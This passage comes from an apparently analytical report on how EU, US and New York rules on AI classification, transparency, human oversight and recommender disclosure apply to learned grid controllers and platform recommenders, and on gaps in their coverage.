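| Vehicle dispatch | Sometimes | A separate entry covers allocating work by people's behaviour or traits |
| Recommender | Usually not | The Digital Services Act has its own rules |

It is harder to predict whether the high-risk rules cover advisory tools. The Service Desk treats a detector that supports decisions about critical grid functions as high-risk, but not one that flags anomalies for an operator to check. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalance because their link to harm is indirect, although it accepts that errors in them could affect stability. A grid company might therefore avoid the high-risk rules by having a person approve each of the controller's proposals. Those rules would then not require the company to show that this person could recognise a bad proposal.

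A fallback controller could also keep a learned controller out of the high-risk category. The Service Desk does not treat a maintenance tool for gas pipelines as high-risk, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of it. The owner of a cooling controller with a conventional backup could make the same argument. If engineers wrote all the backup's rules by hand, it would probably not count as AI, so neither controller would be high-risk. This is reasonable if the backup works, but the AI Act would not require anyone to check that it does.

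These examples don't settle the law. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), Secure Privacy expected a final version of the guidelines by the end of that year.

### When the duties begin

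The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It delayed the start of the high-risk duties for infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the duties start on 2 August 2028. In December 2026, an operator's main duty under the Act is therefore mild. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of the AI they work with, but under the Omnibus it need not guarantee any particular level.

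Systems already in use when the high-risk duties begin remain exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers further units of the same model sold after the duties begin. This suits products with a fixed design, but engineers may retrain a learned controller every few weeks or every day. If retraining doesn't count as a significant change, a grid company could install a controller in November 2027, replace its policy many times and stay exempt.

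### Interpreting, overseeing and stopping

Three articles of the AI Act contain most of the requirements that matter for a controller without language. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, features that help explain its output.

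Article 14 requires that the people in charge of a system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, guard against trusting it too much, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state". On a grid, the operator would need a fallback as well as an off switch, because any substations that the controller had split would stay split, and the fallback would have to take over from that state.

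Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate and to resist faults and attacks. It lists backup plans as one way to handle faults. If a system keeps learning in use, its designers must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort later inputs. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically.

None of these articles requires a system to give its reasons in words. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, but that right doesn't cover critical infrastructure systems.

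### Could a grid operator prove that its staff can interpret a policy?

Suppose a learned policy proposes splitting substation 16. Its raw output is a list of switch positions, which few people could interpret unaided. The grid company could build a display that shows which breakers would move, every line's simulated loading before and after the split, and what would happen if any one component then failed. The display could also warn when conditions are outside the range that engineers have tested, though even a good display wouldn't prove that anyone understands it.

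The company would also have to test its staff. Suppose its operators judge 60 recorded proposals, half of which contain a planted fault. A faulty proposal might relieve line 12 but leave the grid unable to survive the loss of another line, or it might depend on a faulty sensor. The operators predict what each action will do, then accept or reject it. They reject 27 of the 30 faulty proposals and accept 27 of the 30 sound ones.

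That would be good evidence, unlike the GridOptions usability test, which included no bad advice. But with only 30 faulty cases, the operators' true detection rate could be as low as about 73 per cent, even if the cases are independent.

Faulty proposals would also be rarer in service than in the test. If one in 100 were faulty, the same operators would reject 9 of the 10 faulty proposals in every 1,000, along with 99 of the 990 sound ones, so more than nine in ten of their rejections would be mistaken. These mistakes might do little harm if each led only to some extra redispatch, but operators who were usually wrong to object might stop objecting. The company would therefore need to repeat the test regularly.

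The company could add logs, records of overrides and reruns of the policy with altered inputs, but all this evidence together would still not fully explain why the policy chose the split. The company has a strong case if interpreting an output means knowing what the output will do and when to distrust it, but not if it means knowing what caused the output. Technical standards could help settle this, but they are late, which is one reason the European Parliament and Council give for postponing the duties.

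### What recommenders must disclose

The Digital Services Act, which already applies, requires all but the smallest platforms to state in plain language the main parameters of their recommenders and why some parameters matter more than others. Platforms don't have to publish the weights, so a statement that "posts you are likely to reply to rank higher" might comply without telling users how much a reply counts.

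Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Every year, they must assess the risks that their services, including their recommenders, pose to such things as elections, children and mental health. They must then reduce the risks they find and pay for an independent audit. They must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, give approved researchers access to data, and explain to regulators, on request, how their algorithms are designed and tested.

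The risk assessments suit a system that can't explain itself, because they cover its effects on many people rather than why it produced a particular ranking. But each platform assesses itself first, and effects on well-being are hard to detect even in large experiments. Platforms don't have to make the version without profiling the default, and few people change a default. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it, because the apps kept returning them to the profiled one.

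In December 2025, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. These had little to do with ranking, but the Commission's actions in early 2026 dealt more directly with recommenders. In January, it extended an investigation of X to cover the change to a recommender based on Grok. In February, it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including its personalised recommender, broke the law. TikTok could contest that finding before any final decision.

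The Omnibus also made the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act for AI systems built into the largest platforms. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Office's powers include remote and on-site inspections. Review of these systems starts with the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act, so a platform doesn't begin with two separate examinations.

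### Guidance for control rooms

The most detailed international advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote with eight other agencies. The nine agencies come from seven countries. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. Following the advice is voluntary.

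Much of the advice from CISA and its partners matches the methods engineers already use on learned controllers. They advise operators to test on separate equipment before live use, log inputs and outputs, set safe operating limits, and decide in advance when to return to a system without AI. They also recommend comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, and training staff to check the AI against other sensors. They advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, partly because problems can grow before operators notice them. That would rule out autonomous controllers such as Google's cooling system.

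The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets the standards for the American high-voltage grid, which become binding once the federal energy regulator approves them. They mostly regulate how companies run the grid, whatever software they use. For example, companies must staff real-time control desks with certified operators, and transmission operators must ensure that the grid's condition is assessed at least every 30 minutes. A company that let a learned controller switch lines would still have to meet both requirements.

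NERC's cybersecurity standards also require companies to test certain software changes on their most critical systems before making them, to check that security protections still work. A retrained policy could pass such a test and still make worse switching decisions than the old one.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary, general framework for managing AI risks, which CISA recommends to infrastructure operators. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024, but much of it concerns invented facts and harmful text, which a switching policy can't produce.

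On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI systems within 60 days and disclose their policies for them, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The order's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, so it includes learned controllers. The order is binding, but it only requires utilities to report on their AI and doesn't yet set rules for how they run it. The commission will compare the policies with accepted governance frameworks, which may give voluntary documents such as NIST's more influence.

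### Do these rules fit a controller without language?

One view is that rules like these assume a system that can explain its decisions. CISA and its partners suggest that operators ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reached its outputs, which a numerical policy can't provide. They also call it an open question whether explanation tools are adequate for operational technology. In *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, an opinion column based largely on interviews with technology suppliers, Knuckey (2026) argues that operators must be able to trace the reasoning behind every suggested action.

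Rules that require reasons for a controller's decisions could make oversight worse. A company could comply by having a language model write fluent explanations that have little to do with the controller's policy, and the simulated rescue experiment suggests that inspectors might not notice.

The opposing view is that most binding rules specify what people must be able to do and leave the means open. A simulation can show what an action will do, a shield can enforce limits, a tested fallback can provide the safe state, and logs can support an investigation. Knuckey's other requirements are also less of an obstacle than they seem. A policy that always takes its highest-rated action responds the same way whenever it receives the same measurements, while suppliers in the column admit that chatbots are not this consistent. A detector can flag unfamiliar inputs for a controller that cannot say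 "I don't know".

The wording of the AI Act supports this second view, especially since lawmakers excluded infrastructure from the right to an explanation. The Act's hardest requirement for these controllers is probably that an operator be able to override the system in any particular situation, because the operator must first recognise that something is wrong. Staff tests can measure how well operators recognise faults that engineers thought to plant, but not faults that the engineers didn't think of.

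The rules' limited coverage is a more serious weakness than their wording. A controller can fall outside the high-risk rules because a person approves its proposals, because a conventional backup exists, or because a company installed it a month before the deadline. Regulators could close much of this gap without asking for explanations if they required companies that rely on human approval or a backup to show that it works by deliberately introducing faults.
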